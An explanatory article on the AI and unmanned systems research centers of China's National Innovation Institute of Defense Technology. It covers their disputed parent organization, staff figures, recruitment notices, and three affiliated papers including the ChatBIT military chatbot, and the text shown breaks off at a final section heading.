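# The artificial intelligence and unmanned systems research centers of China's National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology

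## What are the two centers and where do they sit in the Chinese military?

The National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology (NIIDT) is a Beijing research institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. According to the only account that gives a date, NIIDT set up two centers in early 2018, one for artificial intelligence (AI) and one for unmanned systems (drones, robotic vehicles and other crewless machines). Little about either center is public. English-language accounts, many of them from 2018 to 2020, differ even on which larger organization NIIDT belongs to.

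The two centers are units of NIIDT. According to the better-supported account, NIIDT is an institute of the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), the PLA's highest-level research institution. AMS reports to the Central Military Commission (CMC), the body through which the Party commands the PLA. Another account places NIIDT under the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA university.

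Several of these names have more than one English translation, so a search for one will miss sources that use another.

| Body | Chinese name | English forms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMS | 军事科学院 | Academy of Military Sciences; Academy of Military Science |
| NIIDT | 国防科技创新研究院 | National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology; National Innovation Institute for Defense Technology; National Defense S&T Innovation Institute |
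| AI center | 人工智能研究中心 | Artificial Intelligence Research Center (AIRC) |
| Unmanned systems center | 无人系统技术研究中心 | Unmanned Systems Research Center (USRC); Unmanned Systems Technology Research Center |
| NUDT | 国防科技大学 | National University of Defense Technology |

The third English form of NIIDT's name is the closest to the Chinese. Its "national" comes from 国防 ("national defense"), and the Chinese name has no separate word that describes the institute as national.

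### The 2017 reform of the academy

For most of its history, AMS studied and wrote about war. The PLA founded it in 1958 to develop a Marxist military "science." Joel Wuthnow, a specialist on the Chinese military at the US National Defense University, says in China Brief's *China's "New" Academy of Military Science* (January 2019) that the academy's basic job is to write doctrine, the internal guidelines for using forces at every level from a single engagement to a whole war. Its scholars also publish the authoritative *Science of Military Strategy* and draft China's defense white papers.

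In July 2017 Xi Jinping, who chairs the CMC, presented new flags to the leaders of three institutions: AMS, NUDT and China's National Defense University. He told AMS to become a world-class research institution, and the PLA quickly reorganized it. According to Wuthnow, six mainly technical institutes that had answered to the PLA's former general departments moved into the academy. One was NIIDT, and the others dealt with military medicine, systems engineering, chemical defense, defense engineering and military law. The academy's existing theorists went into two further institutes, one for the study of war and one for political work. The CMC appointed Lieutenant General Yang Xuejun, a former president of NUDT with a doctorate in engineering, as the academy's president.

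The PLA put engineers into an academy of theorists partly to do more research, but also to connect the people who understood new technology with the people who wrote the doctrine for fighting with it. The six institutes' predecessors already had innovative projects under way, and Wuthnow argues that those would have continued wherever the PLA put them, but the PLA lacked that connection. The 2013 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* had almost nothing on AI, robotics or big data as factors in strategy, partly because some of the technology was too new for anyone to know its military use, and partly because the doctrine writers had little if any contact with the PLA's own scientists.

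Scholars at the academy had seen the problem before the reform. In a 2014 essay, one of them, Zhao Xiaozhuo, praised the Prussian theorist Clausewitz for taking "center of gravity" from Newtonian physics, and praised the US military for building technology into its doctrine. The PLA calls the remedy 理技融合, "theory-technology integration", according to 2019 slides for the Jamestown Foundation by Elsa Kania, an American analyst of Chinese military technology. Xi used much the same language when he addressed AMS in July 2017 and when he inspected it in May 2018.

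The academy has kept its wider remit. In a 2021 profile issued under its Chinese name, 军事科学院, it says it is responsible for innovation in both military theory and defense technology. It reports doing research in 11 broad academic fields and having 25 members of China's two national academies of science and engineering on its staff. These figures cover the whole academy, and NIIDT is one of its eight institutes. A graduate recruiting notice for 军事科学院 (2024), written by a team that builds systems for testing AI and finding software flaws, still lists AI among the academy's main fields but does not mention NIIDT or the two centers.

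### Intelligentization, decision-making and autonomy

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes three phases of military modernization in Chinese doctrine, which often overlap: mechanization (机械化), informatization (信息化) and intelligentization (智能化). Mechanization equips the armed forces with engines and armor. Informatization adds information technology, which improves command, guides precision strikes and extends operations into space and cyberspace. Intelligentization, the phase in which the centers' research is supposed to be useful, is broadly the use of AI and other advanced technologies for defense.

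In 2017, the year of the AMS reform, Xi told the Party congress that the PLA should reach basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and also speed up intelligentization. The PLA was therefore to start the third stage before finishing the first two. The reforms that reshaped AMS were aimed mainly at the second stage, informatization. Wuthnow describes their operational purpose as preparation for "informationized local war", for example over Taiwan. Intelligentization was still a goal in March 2026, when *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) identified integration as the key to it.

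Two narrower terms matter for the centers' work. Intelligent decision-making is the use of software to propose or choose courses of action, from advising a human commander to controlling a whole simulated force. Autonomy is the degree to which a machine can carry out a task without continuous human control.

Driving illustrates the difference between decision-making and autonomy. A navigation app compares possible routes and recommends one, but a person does all the driving, so the app provides decision-making without autonomy. A driver-assistance system does the reverse. It keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead by itself, but doesn't choose where the car goes. A driverless taxi both chooses its route and drives itself. Among military systems, a program that ranks three plans of attack for a general resembles the app, and a drone that can hold its search pattern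 after losing its radio link resembles the lane-keeping system.

Analysts of the PLA make a similar distinction. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Asian Research, a US think tank, treats unmanned systems as an application of AI that outsiders can already observe. It describes AI in battlefield command and control as the next application, but a distant one. In October 2018, Zeng Yi, an executive at a large Chinese arms manufacturer, compared mechanized equipment to the human hand and said that AI systems would be like the brain in future wars.

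The reported division of labor between the two centers is less clear than their names suggest, since the AI center's subjects include robotics and networks for drone swarms. NIIDT is also not the only part of AMS that researches decision-making. In January 2018 the *People's Daily* praised the academy's War Institute, which works on military theory, for a new laboratory that had developed ways to simulate joint campaigns in computer-assisted wargames.

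### Founding and leaders

The basic facts about the centers come from *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, a February 2019 report by the American analyst Gregory Allen for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met leaders of military AI research organizations, among others. According to his report, NIIDT created both centers in early 2018 and based them in Beijing. Yan Ye led the unmanned systems center and Dai Huadong led the AI center. Each already had more than 100 research staff.

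The date is consistent with the reform, which had brought NIIDT into the academy only months before, but Allen is the only source for it and for the two leaders' names. It is unknown whether Yan and Dai kept their posts after February 2019, so it is safest to treat them as the leaders at that time. There is no public record of either center being formally renamed. The longer English name for the unmanned systems center appears to be a fuller translation that includes the word "technology" (技术), and it gives no reason to suspect a second center.

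NIIDT also includes more than the two centers. *Minds at War* (Kania, 2020) describes research institutes within NIIDT for unmanned systems and AI, as well as work on "frontier interdisciplinary" technologies (前沿交叉), such as biotechnology and quantum technology. A paper or project from NIIDT may therefore have nothing to do with either center.

Accounts of NIIDT's origin differ. *Minds at War* says AMS "launched" the institute, which suggests it was new, while Wuthnow writes that the PLA transferred it from the old general departments. Both accounts may describe the same event. Wuthnow refers to "predecessor organizations" of the new AMS institutes, so the PLA could well have assembled existing research units under a new name in 2017. He does not identify NIIDT's predecessor.

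### Which organization is the parent?

Allen calls NIIDT "an NUDT subsidiary" and repeats this in the heading above the passage, but he cites no document for it. The only note on his sentence about the centers concerns Dai, who was also a professor in NUDT's College of Computer Science. Allen may have heard the claim from someone knowledgeable during his meetings in China, but he doesn't say so, and readers can't check it.

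Several sources place NIIDT under AMS. Wuthnow, writing a few weeks before Allen's report came out, gives NIIDT's Chinese name in his list of the institutes that joined AMS in 2017. His account of the reorganization draws on Chinese press reports from that summer and autumn. Kania put NIIDT under AMS in testimony to a US congressional commission in June 2019, as do the titles of the Chinese military press articles she cited there, and she did so again in *Minds at War* in January 2020. Kania was an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, which published Allen's report, and Allen thanks her in his acknowledgments, so the disagreement is hardly one between rival camps.

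NUDT is not part of AMS, so NIIDT cannot be a subsidiary of NUDT and, through it, an institute of AMS. A recruitment notice from 国防科技大学 (2022) describes NUDT as directly subordinate to the CMC, to which AMS also reports. Xi gave the two institutions separate flags in 2017, and Kania's paper for Brookings (2020) lists them as separate authorities on future warfare.

There is much stronger evidence for placing NIIDT under AMS. The Chinese military press and two independent analysts place it there, and one of the analysts ties the institute to a specific reorganization. The only evidence against this is a single unsourced sentence. None of these sources is an official organization chart, and an earlier formal tie to NUDT remains possible, since nobody has published the history of the units that went into NIIDT.

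Dai's professorship probably explains part of the confusion. If the head of the AI center also held a chair at NUDT, a visitor who met him or looked him up would find the university's name attached to him. But a joint appointment would not make the center part of NUDT, and Allen notes no such post for Yan. Yang Xuejun's move from the presidency of NUDT to that of AMS could have led to the same mistake, because the head of NIIDT's parent had until recently run the university. The similar names may also have contributed, since NUDT and NIIDT begin with the same four characters in Chinese, 国防科技, and both end in "of Defense Technology" in English. All three explanations for Allen's mistake are guesses.

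A third candidate in English-language sources is China's Ministry of National Defense. Allen credits the ministry in a heading with establishing the centers, and so does *Artificial Intelligence Technology and China’s Defense System*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, which then discusses AMS as if it were a separate matter. The ministry mostly handles the PLA's dealings with foreign militaries and the public, and it does not command the PLA's research institutes. In both sources, "Ministry of National Defense" is probably a loose way of saying "the Chinese military".

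Which institution the centers belong to affects how much military weight to give their research. Engineers at AMS have the same president as the scholars who write PLA doctrine and orders from Xi to work with them, whereas engineers at a university subsidiary would work mainly among teachers and students. But people at the academy told Wuthnow that its scholars still worked largely in their own communities, scattered over sites in and outside Beijing, and by January 2019 he could find few examples of different institutes working together. He suggested watching for papers with authors from more than one institute.

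## What do official statements and hiring notices say about their work and staff?

No official staff count or project list is known for either center. Allen's February 2019 report gives a headcount for both centers but lists research subjects only for the AI center. Official Chinese statements are mostly about AMS as a whole. The most specific is a 2024 recruitment notice from a team at NIIDT for nine jobs, mostly in software development and AI testing, but it doesn't mention either center by name.

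### The 120 researchers who joined AMS

In January 2018 Chinese state media announced that AMS had gathered 120 researchers from around the PLA. According to Huang's South China Morning Post article *China enlists top scientists in mission to become military tech superpower*, the announcement came from the *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper. More than 95 percent of the researchers had doctorates, and their main specialties included AI-assisted unmanned vehicles and quantum technology.

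The 120 joined AMS, which has eight institutes, and Huang's article does not say how AMS divided them. Some may have been founding staff of the two centers, since the date and half of the subject matter fit. The quantum specialists probably went to neither center, because *Minds at War* lists quantum technology under a separate part of NIIDT's work.

In China Brief, Wuthnow gives a different account of what may be the same people. He writes that AMS set up a program to hire younger civilian experts from science and technology degree courses, and that it brought in 120 new researchers in 2017. A second round of hiring began in mid-2018. He cites an article that the Chinese internet company Tencent carried in April 2018.

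Two separate groups of exactly 120 would be quite a coincidence. One possible explanation is that the PLA employs many civilians, so a civilian researcher could have transferred to AMS from another part of the military, though that would not make the person a new graduate. The transfer account is better supported because the PLA's own newspaper gave it at the time. If it is right, AMS gained researchers from other PLA units, and the total number in the military did not increase.

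Official claims about the academy's output are just as hard to connect to the centers. In May 2018 the *PLA Daily* said AMS had more than 3,300 research tasks under way and had sent more than 100 "high-end research reports" to higher authorities. These totals cover everything from military medicine to engineering. One achievement the Chinese press praised that year was a diesel fuel made from coal.

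### How many people work at the centers?

Three staff figures appear in accounts of the centers, and each counts something different.

| Figure | Date | What it counts | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | January 2018 | Researchers moved to AMS | *PLA Daily*, reported by Huang |
| More than 100 at each center | February 2019 | Research staff of the two centers | Allen, for CNAS, without a stated source |
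| "Several hundred researchers" | June 2019 | Researchers connected with NIIDT | Kania's testimony, which cites Chinese press reports |

Allen gives the only figure for the centers themselves. It may have come from his meetings in China, but he doesn't say so. He also doesn't define "research staff", which might include graduate students or people with a second job elsewhere, like Dai Huadong with his NUDT professorship. Allen described both centers as growing rapidly, and Wuthnow reports a second round of AMS hiring in mid-2018, so a headcount from that period would have gone out of date quickly.

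Allen counts more than 200 people at the two centers together, so even if AMS had sent all 120 transfers there, more than 80 would have had to come from elsewhere. Some probably came from the older research units that the PLA combined into NIIDT, and others may have been new recruits.

Kania gave her figure of "several hundred" at a hearing of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The hearing record is *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019). The figure is consistent with Allen's total for the two centers, but also with a larger number for the whole of NIIDT.

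Kania's notes cite three Chinese reports. A January 2018 article by Xinhua, the state news agency, covers the 120 transfers. A February 2018 article by China Military Network, the PLA's news site, is about gathering talent at NIIDT, and an April 2018 *PLA Daily* article is about how NIIDT organizes research. The Xinhua article does little to support "several hundred", because its number is smaller and counts people joining the whole academy. The February article is the most likely basis, because it is about NIIDT's own staff. Until someone confirms that, Kania's figure is best treated as a rough estimate. It also may not be independent of Allen's, since the two analysts knew each other's work.

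### Reported fields of research

According to Allen's report for CNAS, the AI center's staff do basic research into dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military uses. He writes that they apply machine learning (software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand) to robotics, swarm networking, wireless communications and cybersecurity.

A group of drones searching a coastline would need all four. Each drone has to recognize and avoid obstacles, which is a robotics problem. The drones also have to pass messages to one another, and because they move and some crash, the network must keep finding new routes. Machine learning can help by predicting which links are about to fail. In wireless communications, it can help a radio recognize jamming and switch to a clear frequency. In cybersecurity, it can detect unusual traffic that may come from an intruder. These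 are standard uses of the technology, and Allen doesn't name any project at the center.

Allen adds that the AI center "likely" does classified work for the Chinese military and intelligence services. That would be unsurprising for a military laboratory, but it is his inference, and he gives no evidence for it. His list of four areas leaves out intelligent decision-making, but he offers them only as examples, so the center may still have worked on it.

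There is no equivalent list for the unmanned systems center. Allen gives its leader, location and approximate size, but doesn't say what it studies. Unmanned systems include aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submarines, and it's unknown which of these the center worked on in 2018 or how much of the work concerned autonomy.

The April 2018 *PLA Daily* article says NIIDT organizes its research using a "matrix" model. In ordinary management, a matrix organization assigns each employee to both a home department based on specialty and a project team drawn from several departments. A computer vision expert might belong to an AI department but spend two years on a team building a robotic vehicle, reporting to the heads of both.

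If NIIDT uses the word in this sense, people from both centers may work on the same projects, which would help explain why the centers' subjects overlap. Separate headcounts would also be less reliable, since one person could be counted in both. But a label in a newspaper is weak evidence of how an institute works day to day.

AMS has outside partners in similar fields. Wuthnow mentions a 2018 research collaboration between AMS and Guangzhou University on robotics and "intelligent manufacturing". *Minds at War* reports that AMS has set up joint research at Tianjin University on combining human and machine intelligence. Either center could be involved, but both accounts name only AMS.

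### How the PLA recruits researchers

Serving officers move between units on orders, so their transfers produce no job advertisements. Outsiders know about the 120 researchers of 2018 only because the military press chose to publicize them. The PLA advertises more openly for civilians and new graduates.

Graduates can also become officers directly. A 2022 notice from NUDT (国防科技大学) says that new doctoral graduates recruited in science and engineering should come mainly from "double first-class" universities, the institutions and departments that the Chinese government has selected for extra support, although the university may also take graduates of foreign institutions. Applicants must be no older than 34 and must have earned their degree within the normal period through full-time study, not online or part-time.

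Another route is to join as civilian personnel (文职人员), who fill permanent positions in the military without being on active service. According to a recruitment brochure from the Systems Engineering Institute of AMS (军事科学院系统工程研究院), regulations in force since January 2023 make them part of the military's personnel and give them the rights of state employees. They can do technical or managerial work. Every post listed in the brochure, which dates from about 2024, requires a full-time doctorate, in subjects such as computer science, control engineering and "intelligent science". The Systems Engineering Institute is a sister of NIIDT, and its brochure is not evidence about the centers' own staff.

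### The 2024 notice from NIIDT

Four notices from AMS (军事科学院) advertise places with the same team, which the last notice identifies as part of NIIDT. That notice says NIIDT was founded in September 2017, is located in Beijing's Fengtai district, and is subordinate to AMS, not NUDT. The notices circulated through a university careers website and direct applicants to a commercial email address, so they are less authoritative than a published order, but their account of NIIDT's origin agrees with Wuthnow's.

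The team builds systems for evaluating AI, tracing where software code came from and detecting security flaws. It also writes standards for judging whether a technology's supply chain is secure and free of foreign control. In the notice that names NIIDT, it offered these jobs:

| Post | Openings | Main duties | Education and experience | Yearly pay before tax (yuan) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
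| Software engineer | 4 | Design, build and maintain applications | Computing degree; graduate study in compilers, deep learning or a similar field | 120,000–400,000 |
| AI engineer | 3 | Build an AI testing system and maintain its test suites | Bachelor's degree in computing | 160,000–400,000 |
| Standards manager | 1 | Organize the writing of national and military standards | Master's degree; four years in standards work | 180,000–300,000 |
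| Test engineer | 1 | Test products, report results and reproduce faults | Bachelor's degree in computing; normally two years' experience | 120,000–250,000 |

The top salary is worth about $56,000. The notice lists paid leave and the usual social insurance but no permanent military or civilian post, so these were probably contract jobs. Applicants' degrees all had to come from universities in Project 211, an earlier government program for leading universities.

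For the software posts, the team preferred people with experience of large AI models, reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does without seeing its source code) and graph neural networks, a kind of machine learning suited to data about connections. These networks can detect code copied from one program to another by comparing how the parts of each program call on one another. These skills fit the team's work on tracing code and finding flaws. None of the nine posts involves building a drone or advising a commander.

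The same team was recruiting in three other ways at once:

- Graduating students could join the military and continue their studies at AMS. Those who failed to meet the requirements for military service could still enter as civilian students.
- Researchers under 35 could apply for postdoctoral positions paying about 200,000 yuan a year, with the chance of a permanent job afterward. They could work in central Beijing, Wuxi or Changsha.
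- Applicants up to the age of 45, generally with a doctorate, could apply for permanent civilian posts.

Applicants for the student places and civilian posts had to pass a medical examination and a political check, and postdoctoral applicants also faced political vetting. The contract jobs required much less education than the civilian posts, so the 2018 figure of 95 percent with doctorates, which covers a group that AMS had specially selected, would be a poor guide to NIIDT's staff in general.

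It is unclear whether this team belongs to the AI center. Testing AI would be a natural task for the center, and looking for security flaws fits Allen's mention of cybersecurity. But the notice lists AI and software engineering separately among NIIDT's main fields, and the team could belong under either. The other fields listed are communications, aerospace, quantum information, the ocean, biophysics, and science and technology strategy, but not unmanned systems. NIIDT may have counted drones under aerospace and robotic boats under the ocean, or left the subject out of a short advertisement, so the omission is not evidence that the unmanned systems center had closed.

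A notice like this is good evidence that a team wanted to hire people with certain skills at a certain time, but it doesn't show that anyone took the jobs or that the planned systems worked. The team also claims "many important results" without naming any. The PLA's central recruitment website could provide evidence of actual hiring. According to 军事科学院系统工程研究院, the military publishes the results of open competitions for civilian posts there.

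No known recruitment notice names either center. This is weak evidence that they weren't hiring, because the PLA often hides the employer's identity. One list of officer posts for graduates included a post for an engineer with a doctorate at "a certain army research institute" in Beijing. A center could advertise under a similar label without outsiders recognizing it.

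## What do their published papers show about machine decision-making and autonomy?

Three papers from 2024 and 2025 list NIIDT as the institution of at least one author. The first is about making simulated robots better at following directions, the second is about recognizing speech in loud noise, and the third describes a chatbot that answers military questions. None names the AI center or the unmanned systems center, and none reports a test on a real robot or vehicle.

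Three papers are too few to show that the centers' names have gone out of use. All three list the authors' affiliations only down to the institute, one level below AMS, so readers can't tell a researcher at the AI center from one in NIIDT's quantum group. A military institute also decides what its staff may publish, and classified work stays out of public journals, so the published papers probably lean toward civilian problems that the authors can test on public data.

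The "Defense Innovation Institute" named in English in two of the papers is almost certainly NIIDT. Its postcode in the robot paper, 100071, is the same as the one listed for NIIDT under its Chinese name in the chatbot paper. Another part of AMS has a different postcode.

### How a group of machines learns to cooperate

The AI center's reported subjects include robotics and drone swarms. None of the three papers uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, a common way to train groups of machines, though NIIDT researchers may have published on it elsewhere. EBSCO's *Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL)* explains that in reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and gradually adjusts its strategy according to the rewards it receives. With several machines, each one's best action can depend on what the others do.

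Suppose two simulated robots have to search six rooms in a line, numbered 1 to 6. Both start in the doorway between rooms 3 and 4. At each time step, each robot moves one room to the left or right and searches the room it enters. Researchers would describe the task like this:

- The state is the full situation at one moment: where both robots are and which rooms they have searched.
- A partial observation is what one robot can detect. Here each robot knows its own position and past moves but can't see its partner.
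- The joint action is the pair of moves the robots make at the same time, such as left for one and right for the other.
- The shared reward, r_t, is a number that both robots receive at time step t. Here the team gets one point for each room that neither robot had searched before.
- The discounted return, G = Σ γ^t r_t, is the sum of all the rewards, with later ones counting for less. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, and t starts at 0.

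With γ = 0.9, if the robots split up, they search two new rooms at each of three steps, so G = 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42. If both go left, they search rooms 3, 2 and 1 together for one point each. They then spend two steps walking back through searched rooms before they reach rooms 4, 5 and 6, so G = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.59 + 0.53 + 0.48 = 4.31. The team earns six points either way, and splitting up is better only because the points come sooner.

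The robots may still have trouble learning to split up. They both observe the same thing at the start, so if they run copies of a program that always gives the same move for the same observation, they will go the same way every time. A programmer can fix this by including a different number in each robot's observation or by training a separate program for each robot. If each robot instead picked a direction at random and kept to it until it reached the end, they would split up half the time and average a return of about 4.87.

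The shared reward also doesn't show how much each robot's move contributed. Many algorithms estimate the return for the whole team and divide the estimate into a score for each robot; *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. After training, each robot can choose its own highest-scoring move. The simplest method adds the robots' scores together, which cannot represent the search task correctly. Going left is good for one robot only if the other goes right, so no single score for "left" can be correct. The robots may still learn to split up if one happens to start favoring one side during training. Researchers have also developed more flexible ways of combining the scores.

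Researchers often test these algorithms in the strategy game StarCraft II. Hong and colleagues, who work at Peking University and three other universities, not at NIIDT, argue that the most popular StarCraft II test mainly rewards fine control of individual units. Other researchers have found that algorithms can win by exploiting the weaknesses of an opponent that never changes its tactics. Hong and colleagues therefore built 12 scenarios meant to require strategy, each based on a classical Chinese stratagem, and tested 21 algorithms on them.

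In one scenario, 14 enemy units attack a base, and the seven friendly units are too far away to reach it in time. The intended solution is to approach the enemy's base, because the scenario's designers programmed every attacker to turn back as soon as that happens. An algorithm that wins this way has learned a rule of the game, but a real opponent might keep attacking. Success in a simulator is therefore weak evidence of how a system would perform outside it.

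The methods are also general, and militaries outside China fund research on them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022) lists the funders of the Autonomous Agents Research Group, which develops algorithms for cooperating machines. They include the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the US Office of Naval Research, as well as British research councils and Google. A PLA affiliation on such a paper would show who did the work, but not how the PLA planned to use it.

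### Following directions through a building

The robot paper is about a single machine that follows written directions. If the robot is told to walk behind the chairs, turn right, climb the stairs and stop on the seventh step, it has to recognize the chairs and the stairs and keep track of which parts of the instruction it has already carried out.

Programs learn to do this from examples of routes paired with directions. Few examples show which words go with which stretch of the route or with which object, because people have to add those labels by hand. Cui, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations*, built software that writes directions and labels them automatically. It works in six steps:

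1. It picks a route through a scanned building and cuts it into short stretches.
2. An object detector finds a landmark on each stretch, such as a chair.
3. The software chooses one of 108 sentence templates to describe the movement, for example a slight left turn followed by a walk toward the left side of the chair.
4. A language model rewrites the sentence to sound more like directions from a person.
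5. Another model works out which noun in the new sentence refers to the landmark.
6. The software joins the stretches and their sentences into a complete route with directions.

This produced 534,810 instructions for 178,270 routes. The standard collection of directions written by people, called R2R, has about 21,500 instructions for 7,189 routes.

The team tested the new data in Matterport3D, a simulator made from photographic scans of real buildings. It took four existing navigation programs and replaced the artificial training data that each had used before with its own. A program succeeded if it stopped within three meters of the goal. These are the results in 11 buildings that the programs had not seen in training:

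| Navigation program | Success with earlier artificial data | Success with the new data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SF | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| EnvDrop | 52.2% | 55.8% |
| RecBERT | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| HAMT | 65.7% | 67.2% |

The new data helped all four programs in unfamiliar buildings, but helped the best one least. SF's success rate fell slightly, from 66.0 to 64.3 percent, in buildings used to train it. Cui and colleagues got their highest score by also using the labels that link nouns to landmarks, which raised success to 71.1 percent of routes in the same 11 buildings and 68.3 percent in a separate set of 18.

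The work is about autonomy more than decision-making, since a person chooses the route and the program follows it without further help. The simulator makes this much easier than it would be for a real robot. At each step, the program picks its next position from a list of points where a camera once stood, so it can't bump into a chair or slip on the stairs, and it doesn't have to control motors. The team trained its models on no more than four graphics processors at a time, which is within reach of an ordinary university laboratory.

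### Recognizing speech in loud noise

People may also want to give machines spoken instructions, but speech recognition often fails in noisy places. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AVE Speech*, tried to solve this by combining sound with video of the speaker's lips and electrical signals from six face and neck muscles, recorded with electrodes on the skin. Background noise hardly affects the muscle signals.

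The team recorded 100 volunteers reading the same 100 short Mandarin sentences ten times each, which gave about 55 hours of each kind of signal. A patient or an elderly person might need these sentences, such as "I'm hungry" or "My blood pressure is high." The researchers trained a separate neural network on each kind of signal and then another network to combine them. They used 70 of the volunteers for training and tested the system on 20 others. For the noise tests, they added artificial noise to the sound recordings afterward.

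| Noise | Correct with sound alone | Correct with all three signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.45% | 99.87% |
| As powerful as the speech | 80.45% | 99.12% |
| Ten times as powerful as the speech | 8.78% | 95.51% |

The combined system was far more accurate than sound alone in loud noise, but a lip-reading network alone got 98.55 percent right. Lip reading without the sound and muscle signals would therefore have worked better in the loudest noise. Zhou and colleagues point this out and call for better ways of combining signals. The muscle signals were the weakest of the three when there was no noise, with 75.53 percent correct on their own, partly because muscles differ between people.

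These scores come from an easy version of the problem. The system only had to choose among sentences it had been trained on, whereas an ordinary dictation program has to recognize new ones. The volunteers sat in a quiet, normally lit room and tried to keep still. They were aged 18 to 40 and had no known speech impairment, although the paper presents the work as a way to help elderly people and people who have difficulty speaking.

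The work could have a military use, since a soldier in a loud vehicle would have a similar problem, but the published experiments don't test one. The funding the team acknowledges comes from civilian programs, including a provincial laboratory for special education.

### The Tianjin center and shared affiliations

The robot and speech papers list two addresses for most of their authors, the Defense Innovation Institute in Beijing and the Tianjin Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center. The second appears to be the AI center in Binhai, a coastal district of Tianjin, that AMS helped set up as a partner. It is separate from NIIDT's own AI center, despite the similar names.

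The robot paper has five authors. Three list both institutions, one lists only the Tianjin center, and one lists the Tianjin center and Tianjin University. The speech paper has six authors. Five list both institutions, including one who also lists the Harbin Institute of Technology, and the sixth is at Tianjin University. These links are consistent with the joint research at Tianjin University that Kania describes in *Minds at War*.

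An address on a paper doesn't show who pays a researcher, where the experiments took place or who asked for the work. An author with addresses in both Beijing and Tianjin could be an AMS employee posted to Tianjin or a civilian there with an honorary position in Beijing. It is unclear whether the author who lists only the Tianjin center has any connection to the PLA. The speech paper's authors write that the ethics committee of "our university" approved the recordings, but they don't name the university, and four of the six list no university.

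Papers with shared addresses can be counted twice when measuring institutions' output. The robot and speech papers each list both NIIDT and the Tianjin center, so adding the two institutions' totals would count two papers as four. Despite their long author lists, the two papers probably come from one research group, since Liang Xie and Erwei Yin are authors of both and Yin is the contact for both.

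### Who built the chatbot?

The best-known research with an NIIDT author is ChatBIT, a chatbot based on one of the Llama models that the American company Meta makes available for others to download and modify. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built it for military use, in a story that also appeared as Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). The research itself is in Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, published in the Chinese journal 国防科技 ("National Defense Technology"). The journal's record gives an institution for each of the six authors:

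| Authors | Institution | Part of AMS? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang Huaping, Li Chunjin, Li Yugang | Beijing Institute of Technology | No |
| Wei Shunping | Minzu University of China | No |
| Geng Guotong | Military Science Information Research Center | Yes |
| Li Weiwei | NIIDT | Yes |

One of the six authors, Li Weiwei, belonged to NIIDT, but the record doesn't place Li in either of its centers. The Military Science Information Research Center is a different part of AMS. The first author and two others were at the Beijing Institute of Technology, a civilian university with close ties to the defense industry. The "BIT" in "ChatBIT" is probably the university's initials. The work had a grant from Beijing's natural science foundation.

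Reuters names both AMS organizations and both universities, but doesn't say which AMS researcher belongs to which organization. Other accounts give the PLA more of the credit. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, attributes ChatBIT to "researchers from AMS". A Singaporean commentary, RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), describes the team as affiliated with the PLA. Both descriptions fit two authors but, judging by their printed addresses, not the four at universities. Someone who relied on these accounts could easily conclude that ChatBIT was a project of the AI center, but there is no evidence of that.

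Reuters reported that the team used Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, but the paper's abstract gives "LLaMA-13B", the name of a model from the original Llama series of February 2023. The abstract is the better source, so the chatbot was probably based on the older model.

The team wanted a chatbot that would make fewer things up when answering questions about open-source intelligence, meaning information from public sources. It collected about 100,000 records of military dialogue online and used them to fine-tune the Llama model, which means training an already trained model further on a narrower subject. According to Cheung, the researchers used low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of new numbers to the model and trains only those. This takes much less computing power than retraining the whole model.

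In the Reuters story, Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of words and word fragments used to train most language models. The comparison is a little unfair, because ChatBIT was built on a Meta model already trained on general language, and the new records were only used to specialize it. Meta also had a reason to play down the project, because its terms prohibit military use of its models.

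The test results are a better reason for doubt. Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another chatbot based on a Llama model, using BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. The team concluded that its answers were more accurate and reliable, but these scores don't measure accuracy directly. For example, "The laboratory never studies drones" shares nearly all its words with "The laboratory studies drones" but contradicts it. Fine-tuning on military text could also raise the scores just by teaching the model to use military vocabulary.

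The paper does include examples of better answers. In one that Cheung describes, ChatBIT correctly explained the US Army Research Laboratory's work and Vicuna-13B got it wrong. But the researchers chose which examples to print, so these can't show how often ChatBIT was right. Reuters also reported that ChatBIT had beaten models "roughly 90 per cent as capable" as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. That figure is a claim about Vicuna-13B and doesn't mean that anyone compared ChatBIT with GPT-4.

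ChatBIT is only loosely an example of machine decision-making, because it answered questions and a person would have had to decide what to do with the answers. The team wrote that it would explore uses in strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Cheung reports that AMS experts considered the chatbot ready for military question-answering and operational support, but Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, cautioned that the researchers had not specified whether it was in service. China's defense ministry, the researchers and their institutions did not respond to Reuters' questions.

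## How do Western and Chinese writers describe the centers, and on what evidence?

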